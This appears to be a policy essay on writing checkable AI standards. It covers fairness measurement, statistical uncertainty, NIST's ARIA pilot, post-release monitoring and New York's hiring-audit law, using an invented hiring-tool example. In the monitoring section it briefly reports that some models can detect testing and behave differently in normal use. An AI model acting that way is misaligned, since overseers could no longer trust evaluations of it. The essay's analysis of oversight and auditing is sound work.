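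The European Commission has been more forceful. Hennessy and Mügge, whose evidence includes ten interviews and many off-the-record conversations, report that the Commission admits it has intervened in exceptional ways, joining working-group discussions, particularly on difficult questions about rights. This gives a public authority some say in how the standards balance rights, which partly answers the objection about private bodies. But Hennessy and Mügge warn that overt interference could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation. Commission officials also intervene in meetings that the public can't attend, whereas a court has to publish its reasons.

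## Measuring properties that depend on context

A provider that agrees to look for unfair treatment still has to measure it. An AI system's fairness or accuracy, unlike a machine's weight, can change with the people involved, the task or the date, even if nobody alters the system.

### What counts as "a good applicant"

The hiring tool ranks people by how good they would be at the job, which nobody can observe from an application. Social scientists call a concept like this a *construct*, and they measure it through something observable that they believe is related to it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many of the harms attributed to unfair AI come from a mismatch between the construct and what is used to measure it.

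Suppose the provider uses past hiring decisions as its stand-in, so that a "good applicant" is someone who resembles the people managers hired. Those decisions partly reflect ability, but they also reflect personal referrals, prejudice and the number of vacancies that month.

*Construct validity* is how well a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. The hiring questions in the table are invented.

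| Aspect | What it concerns | A question about the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Whether the results look plausible | Do experienced recruiters think the top-ranked applicants look good? |
| Content validity | Whether the measure covers the whole concept and nothing else | Do past decisions capture skills that managers never looked for? |
| Convergent validity | Agreement with established measures of the same concept | Do people who rank high also do well on a practical work test? |
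| Discriminant validity | Whether the measure picks up a different concept | Does the score follow family wealth more closely than it should? |
| Predictive validity | Whether it predicts related facts that the model didn't use | Do high-ranked recruits do better work a year later? |
| Hypothesis validity | Whether it supports sensible theories about the concept | Do people score higher after relevant training? |
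| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the measure | Do applicants start writing for the tool instead of the job? |

Ordinary model testing can miss properties that depend on context. Developers usually hold back part of their data and check how well the model predicts it. If the data are past hiring decisions, a tool with a perfect score reproduces the managers' choices, including the bad ones. Comparing the tool with a competitor's wouldn't reveal this problem if both learned from the same kind of record.

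The question about job performance is probably the most useful, but the employer can answer it only for people it hires. With 500 vacancies and 50,000 applications, that is 1% of applicants. If the tool undervalues applicants with long career breaks, they don't get hired, and the employer has no record showing that they would have done well. The employer could find out by interviewing some low-ranked applicants chosen at random, though it would have to pay for the extra interviews.

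A measurement should also be *reliable*, meaning that repeating it gives similar results. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links random error to poor reliability and systematic error to poor validity. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. They also describe Britain's Universal Credit system, which measured people's income over one-month periods. Someone paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to have earned two months' wages in one month, and so lose benefits. Moving the start date and measuring again would have exposed the error. Repetition doesn't expose every error, though, because a tool can be reliable and still rank women too low every year.

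According to Jacobs and Wallach, validity is always a matter of degree, "not a yes/no box to be checked". This makes it difficult to write into a standard, because a provider must either meet a "shall" requirement or fail it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that construct validity still gets limited attention in AI evaluation. A standards committee could at least require providers to document the construct, what they measure as a stand-in for it, and the evidence connecting the two.

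### Fairness measures that conflict

Fairness is a construct too, and people disagree about what it means. Some want a tool to treat similar individuals alike, while others compare how it treats groups. There are several measures for comparing groups, and it can be mathematically impossible for a tool to satisfy them all.

The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool used in the US justice system to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score meant the same for both groups, because similar shares of those who received one went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined data on 6,150 defendants and found support for both claims. This relation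 explains how both can be true:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

In the hiring example, the tool "selects" an applicant by ranking them high enough for a recruiter to read the application. The symbols then have these meanings:

- p, the base rate, is the share of a group's applicants who are good.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected applicants who are good.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of good applicants whom the tool fails to select.
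- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool selects.

The relation follows from counting the applicants the tool selects. Among N applicants, it selects p × (1−FNR) × N suitable ones and, for each of these, (1−PPV)/PPV unsuitable ones. Dividing the number of unsuitable applicants selected by the total number of unsuitable applicants, (1−p) × N, gives the false-positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ.

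In another invented example, the employer's 50,000 applicants come from two groups of equal size, and recruiters still read 10,000 applications.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Good applicants (base rate) | 7,500 (30%) | 2,500 (10%) |
| Selected applicants (selection rate) | 7,500 (30%) | 2,500 (10%) |
| Good applicants among those selected (PPV) | 4,500 (60%) | 1,500 (60%) |
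| Good applicants not selected (FNR) | 3,000 (40%) | 1,000 (40%) |
| Unsuitable applicants selected (FPR) | 3,000 (17.1%) | 1,000 (4.4%) |

The provider could argue that a suitable applicant has a 60% chance of selection in either group, and that a high rank means the same in both. A critic could answer that an unsuitable applicant from group A is almost four times as likely to reach a recruiter as one from group B. Group B's selection rate is also only 33% of group A's, which fails the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb in US employment practice that a rate below 80% of the highest group's suggests discrimination.

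If the tool were changed to pass and recruiters still read 10,000 applications, at least 4,444 would have to come from group B. Only 2,500 people in that group are suitable, so even if the tool found all of them, 44% of those selected from the group would be unsuitable.

How serious each error is also depends on the setting. A false positive may put a defendant in jail, but it gives a job applicant an undeserved chance. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. A horizontal standard that imposed one fairness measure on every sector would therefore be wrong for some of them.

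The base rates are also measurements. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false-negative rate were equal for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false-positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. But COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest, and Jacobs and Wallach object that this counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. If police arrest one group more readily, that group's base rate partly reflects police behavior.

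The hiring figures could have the same flaw. Suppose managers have overlooked good people in group B, and the true number of them is 7,500, as in group A. The tool selects only 2,500 people from group B, so it must miss at least 5,000 of the 7,500 good ones, which is at least 67%, compared with 40% in group A. The equal rates in the table would then come from the managers' prejudice.

Jacobs and Wallach argue that choosing between fairness measures means choosing between values, and that presenting the choice as mathematics makes it harder for the people affected to take part. A committee that writes one formula into a standard makes the choice for everyone. If it leaves the choice open, each provider can pick a measure that its tool passes. A reasonable compromise would be to let providers choose but require them to justify the choice and publish their results on the other common measures.

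### Too few applicants to tell

A provider that has chosen a measure may still lack the data to use it. Suppose 100 people from a minority group apply and the tool selects 17, while the selection rate for the reference group is 20%. The ratio of the two rates, the kind of figure New York City's bias-audit law relies on, is 0.17/0.20 = 0.85, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule. If it had selected two fewer minority applicants, the ratio would have been 0.75 and the tool would have failed.

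The standard error of the minority rate is √(0.17 × 0.83/100), or about 3.8 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 9.6% to 24.4%. Dividing by the reference rate of 20% gives a ratio between 0.48 and 1.22, so the data are compatible with a tool that selects minority applicants at half the reference rate and with one that slightly favours them. This calculation treats the 20% as exact. If that rate also came from a small sample, the interval would be wider.

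A strict pass mark would often give the wrong result at this sample size. A tool that truly selected both groups at 20% would fail about 13% of the time, while a tool with a true ratio of 0.7 would pass about 32% of the time. The provider would need roughly 5,400 minority applicants for an observed ratio of 0.85 to be clearly above 0.8.

Few employers receive that many. The provider could combine data from all its customers, but an average across 100 employers can hide one where the tool works badly. For the 20 applicants a year who use speech software, a selection ratio would be too imprecise to be useful, and the provider would have to examine individual cases. Sampling error also affects benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* reports that NIST has issued guidance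 on the statistical validity of benchmarks.

### Repeating a test, and repeating it later

An assessor who reruns a provider's test should get a similar result. Bisconti and Galisai explain why this is difficult for AI. Many systems generate their outputs partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same input. Engineers can remove most of the variation by fixing the *seed*, the number that starts the random process, and by keeping the hardware and software the same. But customers use the system on busy, changing servers, so a result from a controlled test may not describe the product they get.

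Their solution is to define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties, without requiring identical outputs. A standard based on this idea could ask for the following steps:

1. Fix the seeds and software versions, and take a baseline measurement.
2. Vary the conditions in ways that reflect real use, such as different hardware or differently worded inputs, and measure again.
3. Report how much the results vary, with confidence intervals, and compare the variation with limits declared in advance.
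4. Give outside assessors a copy of the test environment so that they can run the test themselves.

If the hiring tool missed 38%, 40% and 41% of good applicants in three runs, and the declared limit was a spread of five percentage points, the measurement would count as reproducible. This definition is practical, but it can hide arbitrary treatment of individuals. If 500 people near the cut-off changed places with 500 others in every run, the share of good applicants missed could stay the same while chance decided which ones were missed. Providers should report how many individual results change between runs as well as how much the overall rate changes.

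Bisconti and Galisai would put tests like these in the horizontal standard and the thresholds in sector standards. For an AI system that helps doctors decide which patients to treat first, a medical standard could set a minimum *sensitivity* (the share of ill patients it identifies) and *specificity* (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). It could also require the system's stated confidence to be accurate for each demographic group. A rail standard could use the same tests with different limits, and laboratories could reuse their tools and expertise.

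The plan depends on somebody writing the sector standards. A medical committee can build on existing methods for assessing health technology, but a recruitment committee would have less to build on. Until a committee agrees on limits for hiring tools, providers would keep setting their own.

Test results also go out of date. Suppose applicants begin using chatbots to write their applications. A clear, well-organised letter used to be some evidence of a careful worker, but now almost everyone sends one. The tool hasn't changed, yet it misses more good applicants. This is called *drift*, and a test before the sale can't detect it. Repeating every test after every change would be too expensive, so Bisconti and Galisai want standards to specify what providers should monitor continuously, what they should test periodically, and which changes should trigger a formal reassessment.

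### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried to build context into its tests through its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications. Each application was a chatbot for at least one of three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning a meal that fits someone's diet, or planning a trip.

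These tasks stand in for more serious ones. According to the full report (NIST, 2025), plot spoilers represent private or dangerous information, meal planning represents risks of personalisation such as harmful bias, and travel planning represents false statements made with confidence. Using stand-ins made the pilot safe to run with members of the public, but it again raises the question of construct validity, because a chatbot that keeps the ending of a series secret may not protect a medical record equally well.

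The pilot tested the applications at three levels. In *model testing*, NIST used a fixed script of 16 prompts across the three tasks, including a request for hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application break its rules. In *field testing*, people used it for ordinary purposes and then filled in a questionnaire. An application could break a rule by revealing something it should withhold or by withholding something it should share.

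Seven annotators then made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations. In one set of judgements on whether an application had broken a rule, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times. They couldn't tell in the other 111 cases (15%), although the subjects were only television, food and travel. A smaller "calibrated" set contained 49 violations and 218 non-violations.

NIST combines the annotations and questionnaires into a score called the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it, called a *measurement tree*. The data are at the bottom, and each level summarises the one below, up to a single score at the top. Anyone who doubts that score can trace it down the tree to the data. The example scores below measure validity and reliability on a scale up to 10, where a higher score means more risk.

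| | Application A, travel | Application B, television | Application C, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns that the columns aren't comparable, because each contains a different application and task. Within each column, scores differed by level of testing. The meal planner got its worst score from the scripted prompts and its best from field testing. The television chatbot did the opposite, so a company that ran only the scripted test would have missed its worst result. However, some of these differences may be noise, because the levels use partly different questions and the scores have no uncertainty estimates.

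The scores also depend on how NIST summarised the data. Each overall score equals the highest of the three levels above it. There is a good reason to report the highest level, since an average can hide a serious weakness, but averaging would have given 2.0, 3.4 and 4.2. Lower in the tree, the field testers' five questionnaire scores for the television chatbot were 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0, and the combined figure is their median, 5.00. Using the mean would have reduced the field-testing score from 4.29 to 3.46 and the overall score from 4.29 to 3.55.

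Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that such choices can affect the outcome. Until better methods exist for capturing uncertainty, they consider measurement trees better suited to describing AI models than to comparing them. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* also rules out using ARIA for certification. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief, calls a single number "often insufficient". Later versions may let agencies and industries adapt the scores to their own risk tolerance.

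NIST's more recent work gives organisations even more freedom. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft open for comment until 6 October, has four stages for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. ("TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) For a planned standard on the same subject, NIST also proposes a general framework with requirements that each organisation defines. This flexibility suits the variety of AI systems, but two providers of hiring tools could both follow the framework and produce results that a buyer can't compare.

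### Monitoring after release

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has studied AI systems in use. Its report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. One reason it gives for monitoring is that some models can detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in normal use.

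Rao and colleagues distinguish six things to monitor: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service runs consistently, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and what its large-scale effects are. Human interaction came up more in the workshops than in the papers, which they think may mean researchers have neglected it. This could be the most important category for the hiring tool, since so much depends on the recruiters' spot checks.

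They also list difficulties that affect every kind of monitoring. The hiring examples in the table are invented.

| Difficulty | What it involves | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and tools | No trusted standards; the right measures depend on the use; results vary | Two employers count "missed applicants" differently. |
| Visibility | Developers, suppliers and users each hold part of the information | The provider never sees which applications recruiters open. |
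| Pace of change | Companies add features and users faster than people can check them | An update changes the ranking in the middle of a recruitment round. |
| Incentives | Competition and paperwork discourage openness | The provider fears that reporting an error will help its rivals. |
| Resources | Monitoring takes money, computing power and qualified staff | A small employer has nobody who can interpret the results. |

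"It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said. Some remedies conflict with each other. More detailed logs would make problems easier to find, but they can contain personal data that a company may not lawfully share. Public incident databases could help providers learn from each other's failures, but each uses its own criteria, so simply adding up their cases would be misleading.

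This evidence comes from what experts said and wrote, and it doesn't measure how often each difficulty prevents a company from noticing harm. But it is good evidence that committees don't yet have a settled monitoring method to copy into a standard.

### Should a standard demand numbers?

Because numbers can mislead in so many ways, a committee might ask providers for reasons and consultation instead. Budish (2021) argues for moving in this direction in *AI's Risky Business*. He contrasts a quantified approach to risk, which relies on scientific calculation, with a qualitative one, which combines scientific data with discussion of values among the people involved.

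He argues that the quantified approach assumes experts can calculate almost any risk without making political judgements. He illustrates the dispute with a trade case over the European ban on beef from cattle treated with certain growth hormones. A World Trade Organization panel ruled against the ban in 1997, treating risk assessment as a scientific exercise with no room for social values. The appeal body also found the ban improper but rejected that reasoning. It held that an assessment could include factors a laboratory can't quantify, because the relevant risk is the risk in "human societies as they actually exist".

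Budish wants AI governance to follow the qualitative approach because AI changes quickly, its effects differ between populations, and its greatest risks involve contested ideas such as justice and fairness. He therefore argues that people affected by a system should help define the risk, not only comment on the response. The example of the two groups of job applicants supports his argument, since the formula proves that the fairness measures conflict, but no calculation can settle which of them the employer should satisfy.

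Budish acknowledges that the qualitative approach has drawbacks. Consultation is slow, countries may reach different conclusions about the same product, and officials can present protectionism as concern about risk. He cites the OECD's argument that even a subjective estimate is better expressed as a number, because other people can then examine it and revise it when new information arrives. For example, an employer has little to dispute if the provider of the hiring tool writes that the risk of missing good applicants is "low". If the provider instead writes that the tool misses 40% of them, the employer can ask how the provider knows, who counted as good, and whether the figure applies to warehouse jobs.

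Requiring numbers also makes providers look for problems. A provider that has to report results for each group must find out how each group fares, which it could avoid if it only had to describe its commitment to fairness. Qualitative judgement offers little protection if the people making it have no data.

A standard would do better to require numbers without setting a universal pass mark. For a hiring tool, it could ask for the share of good applicants the tool misses in each group, along with the sample size, the confidence interval, the variation between runs and the date of the test. The provider would also have to explain what it counted as a good applicant, why it chose its fairness measure, and what applicants said when it consulted them. A sector committee could add limits once it had evidence of what good tools achieve. Where a group is too small for these statistics to be informative,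 the provider should have to investigate individual cases. For speech-software users, that would mean reading 20 applications a year.

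## Writing requirements that an auditor can check

Requiring a provider to report its miss rate, or to read 20 applications a year, helps only if someone else can check that it did. Human oversight is harder to check than either. The AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively. If a committee wrote only "Human oversight shall be effective", two auditors could watch the same recruiters and reach opposite but defensible conclusions.

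### One requirement, written three ways

The committee could replace that sentence with a *process requirement*, which prescribes steps; a *performance requirement*, which sets a result; or a *documentation requirement*, which prescribes a record. The wordings in the table are invented.

| | Possible wording | What an auditor could verify | How a provider could comply without reducing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
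| Process | Before each release, the provider shall try out the tool with recruiters and review the results at a meeting that has the power to delay the release. | That the trial and the meeting took place, who attended and what they decided | Hold the meeting and approve every release |
| Performance | When 100 good applications are planted among the low-ranked ones, recruiters shall find at least 60 in their normal working time. | The number found, by repeating the test | Plant applications that are easy to spot |
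| Documentation | The provider shall record each oversight measure, the reason for it and the evidence that it works. | That the file is complete, up to date and consistent with the product | Write a good file about a feature that customers switch off |

If the minutes of twelve meetings show twelve approved releases, every trial may have gone well, or nobody may have dared to object. An auditor could more easily tell which if the standard also required the provider to write down, before each trial, what result would delay the release.

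The performance requirement is the most closely related to the harm, and 100 planted applications are enough to make it workable. If recruiters find or miss each one independently, a tool with a true rate of 70% would fail only about 1% of the time, and one with a true rate of 50% would pass about 3% of the time. A tool at exactly 60% would fail almost half the time, so a sensible provider would aim higher.

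The choice of applications matters more than the sample size. Suppose recruiters find 90% of the tool's obvious mistakes and 30% of its subtle ones. They would find 60% in a test with equal numbers of each, and the tool would pass. But if nine in ten of the tool's real mistakes are subtle, recruiters would find only 36% of all its mistakes at work. The standard would therefore have to stop the provider from choosing the applications, for instance by having the assessor draw them from those the tool has already misjudged.

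Documentation is the weakest of the three on its own, but the other two depend on it, because an auditor usually arrives after the trial is over. The auditor can also compare the documentation with the product. If the file describes a warning about close scores, for example, the auditor can open the software and look for it.

A good clause would combine a planted test with a limit, a duty to repeat it after significant changes, and a record of both. It would still cover only the provider's test, not the employer's office, where recruiters may have half as much time for each application as in the test.

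### Over 500 standards, and how companies get round them

Daniel Schiff, a policy researcher at Purdue University, draws a similar distinction in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (2026) between process-based standards and outcome-based ones, which set targets and leave companies to decide how to meet them. Schiff warns that companies can game targets and reduce procedures to ticking boxes.

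Schiff's chapter describes process standards as easier to verify and, elsewhere, as harder to measure, and both descriptions are right. For example, an auditor can easily verify that a provider consulted job applicants, but can't easily measure whether the provider took any notice of what they said.

Schiff analysed 517 entries in the AI Standards Hub, a database run by Britain's Alan Turing Institute, to show how crowded the field is. The chapter counts them by sector, topic, type and issuing body, using the database's own categories. ISO/IEC, IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union each account for more than 50 entries. There are fewer than 517 distinct standards because the database lists some versions of the same standard separately. Entries for standards that haven't been written yet are also missing details.

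Schiff identifies five challenges:

- Concepts such as fairness and transparency are contested, so a committee tends to write either something too vague to apply or a checklist that ignores context.
- Most standards are voluntary, and a company can choose the convenient parts.
- Organisations face so many overlapping standards that they struggle to tell which are good or relevant.
- AI changes faster than committees can revise their texts.
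- Governments, companies and civil society groups have competing interests, which makes international agreement difficult.

The counts directly support the third challenge. The other four rest on Schiff's reading of other research, since classifying standards by topic doesn't show whether their requirements are vague or whether anyone follows them. The analysis also doesn't show what share of the 517 standards an auditor could check.

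An example in the chapter shows how even a well-meant requirement can fail to achieve its purpose. A company's ethics team wants a panel of ordinary people to advise on a product's risks, but the risk team can't work out how to recruit and pay them or protect trade secrets, and the product team has never run such a panel. If a standard said only that the company "shall involve the public", the company might run an online survey instead and claim conformity.

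Schiff proposes using numbers where they suit the subject, as with carbon emissions, and structured procedures where they don't, as with environmental justice. The chapter leaves it to later research to decide which subjects suit which approach. Human oversight would need both, since a test with planted mistakes can measure how many recruiters catch, but someone still has to judge whether recruiters have the authority to act on them.

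### The Commission's checklist

The European Commission has already taken a position on what makes a requirement in a harmonised standard checkable. It reviews drafts against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Outside consultants often do these reviews, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that its own staff, from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, would do them for the AI Act. Four of the checklist's criteria relate to human oversight.

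| Criterion | What it would mean for human oversight |
|---|---|
| The wording is clear and leaves no room for arbitrary choices. | "Effective" needs a definition or a test. |
| Tests are reproducible and appropriate, so that anyone can verify compliance objectively. | The planted test could qualify, but an auditor's impression of the recruiters could not. |
| The standard doesn't interpret legal requirements or repeat them unsuitably. | The committee can't just copy "effectively" from the Act. |
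| Requirements concern the product's design and properties, and not a company's competence or resources. | "The provider shall employ an expert in screen design" would be a problem. |

Together, these criteria leave the committee little room. It can't repeat the Act's word "effective", but if it decides that finding 60 of 100 planted applications is effective, it comes close to interpreting the law. If it lets each provider choose the number, it has to explain why that choice isn't arbitrary. For acceptable risk, prEN 18228 leaves the choice to the provider.

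In February 2025 about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the draft AI standards. The European Commission reported that the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. It didn't tell the Ombudsman whether the requirements were too detailed or too vague, or which drafts were worst. The criterion on arbitrary choices suggests that vagueness was at least part of the problem.

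When the Commission relied on outside consultants, standards often reached the end of the process with defects that led to rejection or more revision. The officials who now sit in on the AI committee's meetings can object to such defects while the text is still easy to change. However, the review covered only the wording of drafts, and no provider had yet tried to follow them.

### Product properties and people's competence

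The rule against requirements on competence is reasonable for most products. A small company with no safety department can make an excellent ladder, and an assessor can test the ladder without knowing anything about the company. Rules about staff and budgets could also protect large firms from small competitors without making any product safer.

It fits AI less well, since much of the risk depends on how people such as the recruiters work. A committee can turn some requirements about people's work into requirements about the product. For example, "Recruiters shall check low-ranked applications" could become "The system shall place low-ranked applications in each recruiter's list", which an assessor could verify in minutes.

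Other conditions are harder to turn into properties of the tool. Software can make a recruiter open an application but can't make them read it. If the employer halves its recruitment team, each recruiter has twice as many applications to review, even though the tool hasn't changed. No feature can give a junior recruiter the confidence to tell a manager that the ranking is wrong.

The AI Act divides these conditions between different articles, which determines how a harmonised standard can address them. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it, and this requirement suits the checklist. Article 17 directly requires organisational measures, so EN 18286 can include them.

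Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it isn't among the articles the European Commission lists as covered by its request for standards. The European programme therefore doesn't cover the people whose attention matters most in the hiring example, except where the provider can reach them through its instructions for use.

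A committee can't fill that gap just by adding a clause. The version of the checklist in ETSI's *OJEU CITATION EC CHECKLIST* rules out a presumption of conformity for requirements that the legislation doesn't contain, and the standard must not imply one. A provider could follow an extra clause on training recruiters and benefit from it, but would gain no legal protection. In practice, then, legislators decide how much of a sociotechnical account of risk a harmonised standard can support, because a committee that wants to cover an organisational cause of harm has to tie it to a duty in the legislation.

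### What happened in New York

New York City has tried the opposite approach with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. The law puts its duties on employers and requires a simple number. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three main duties for employers that use an automated tool to screen applicants. They must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants that they use the tool. The auditor groups applicants by sex, race and ethnicity and calculates an impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group.

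This requirement looks easy to check, since the calculation is only a division. In the study reported in *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University looked for the results on the websites and recruitment pages of 391 employers between 24 October and 9 November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

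| | Employers | Published an audit report | Published a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The researchers couldn't conclude that the rest were breaking the law, because an employer without a report might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have an unpublished audit. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider finds no evidence of compliance but cannot establish a violation.

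The cause is how the law defines a covered tool. It applies only if the tool's output "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties. The employer in the hiring example would probably be covered, because rank is the only reason that 40,000 applications go unread. But it could argue that the tool only sorts the applications and recruiters make every decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

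The city's definition is sociotechnical because it depends on how people use the software's output as well as on the software itself. It is a better guide to where harm occurs than any list of technologies would be. But applicants and researchers can't see how an employer uses the output, and the employer first decides whether the definition applies.

The AI Act has a milder form of this problem. A provider can decide that a system on the high-risk list doesn't materially influence decisions and so isn't high-risk. But systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption, so a tool that ranks applicants by their personal characteristics couldn't use it.

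Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios fell below 0.8, the four-fifths rule's threshold, but *Null Compliance* gives reasons to doubt that these ratios are typical. Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began.

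Withholding a bad result can be rational for an employer. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a poor one doesn't breach it, but a rejected applicant can use a published ratio as evidence in a discrimination claim. The researchers put the maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), and a lawsuit could cost far more.

The city's rules also leave a lot to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they don't settle how auditors should get access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An employer can leave certain periods out of the historical data as long as it discloses this. Auditors may also omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and the published reports left out 20% of ratios for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups. The auditing company Eticas ran into related problems when it built software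 to automate these audits, including the reliability of the data, the choice of metrics and the inclusion of different groups (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, 2025).

The low publication rates date from only about four months after the law took effect. The sample also leans towards employers that recruit Cornell graduates, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies. These limitations don't weaken the finding about null compliance, which follows from how the city wrote the law.

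### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, later examined how well the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and published its findings in December 2025. The law firm DLA Piper summarized them, as did Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both have a commercial interest in the subject, since DLA Piper advises employers on the law and Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits. Their summaries agree on the main numbers.

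The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

A requirement isn't reliably checkable if one public body can find one violation and another 17 in the same documents. But the wording may not be the main reason for the difference. According to DLA Piper, the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so it might have found more violations if it had followed its own procedure. The 17 are also only potential violations. Even a perfect review of these companies would have missed companies that published nothing.

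The department relied mainly on complaints to find the others. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a lack of complaints is poor evidence of compliance when most complaints never reach the department and few applicants know that a tool has ranked them.

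The two accounts of the department's powers conflict. *Null Compliance* describes a law that gives the department no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt's summary, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department seldom attempts it. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to use technical experts, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

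Enforcement may be getting stricter anyway. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to the law firm's clients, predicts more aggressive and sophisticated enforcement by the department under a new commissioner, with more money and staff. The prediction covers the department as a whole, so its work on hiring tools may or may not benefit.

New York's experience shows that a simple calculation is only one part of an auditable duty, not that numerical requirements fail. Someone also has to establish who must do the calculation, which data it uses, whether the result is made public, and who reviews it afterwards.

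### Would better auditors help?

One proposal is to make sure that auditors are competent. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is meant to do this for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. It adds rules for AI, including what auditors must know, to an existing standard for all certifiers of management systems. An auditor who understands machine learning would be more likely to ask who chose the planted applications in the oversight test.

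Competence would have helped only partly in New York, because the department could have asked experts in the technology office and didn't. ISO/IEC 42006 covers the certification of management systems, so it wouldn't apply to the city's bias auditors or to a European provider that assesses its own hiring tool. The company under audit also still chooses and pays the certifier, so a strict certifier can lose the contract.

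*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) proposes changing who writes the audit methods. It calls fixed auditing standards "actively harmful" because they multiply, contradict each other and go out of date. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model, began accepting images and gained an image generator. An audit designed for the original product would have missed most of those changes. Risks can also change without a new model, as when programmers released AutoGPT in early 2023. It chained together calls to existing language models to pursue plans with many steps, a use that earlier audits hadn't tested for.

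They want a permanent board that keeps revising audit methods, as accounting boards do for financial reporting. The board would have auditors examine the whole development process and the company's safety culture, as well as the finished model. In aviation, assessors ask employees how seriously their company takes safety. An auditor of the hiring tool could ask the provider's engineers, in private, whether any of them had wanted to delay a release and kept quiet. Their answers could reveal doubts missing from the twelve sets of minutes that recorded approval, at least until managers learned to prepare staff for the question.

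In New York, a board could have settled which data an employer may leave out and what access an auditor needs, but it couldn't have made employers admit that they use a covered tool. Financial auditing has less of this problem, because the legal requirement for an audit usually depends on a company's size or whether it sells shares to the public.

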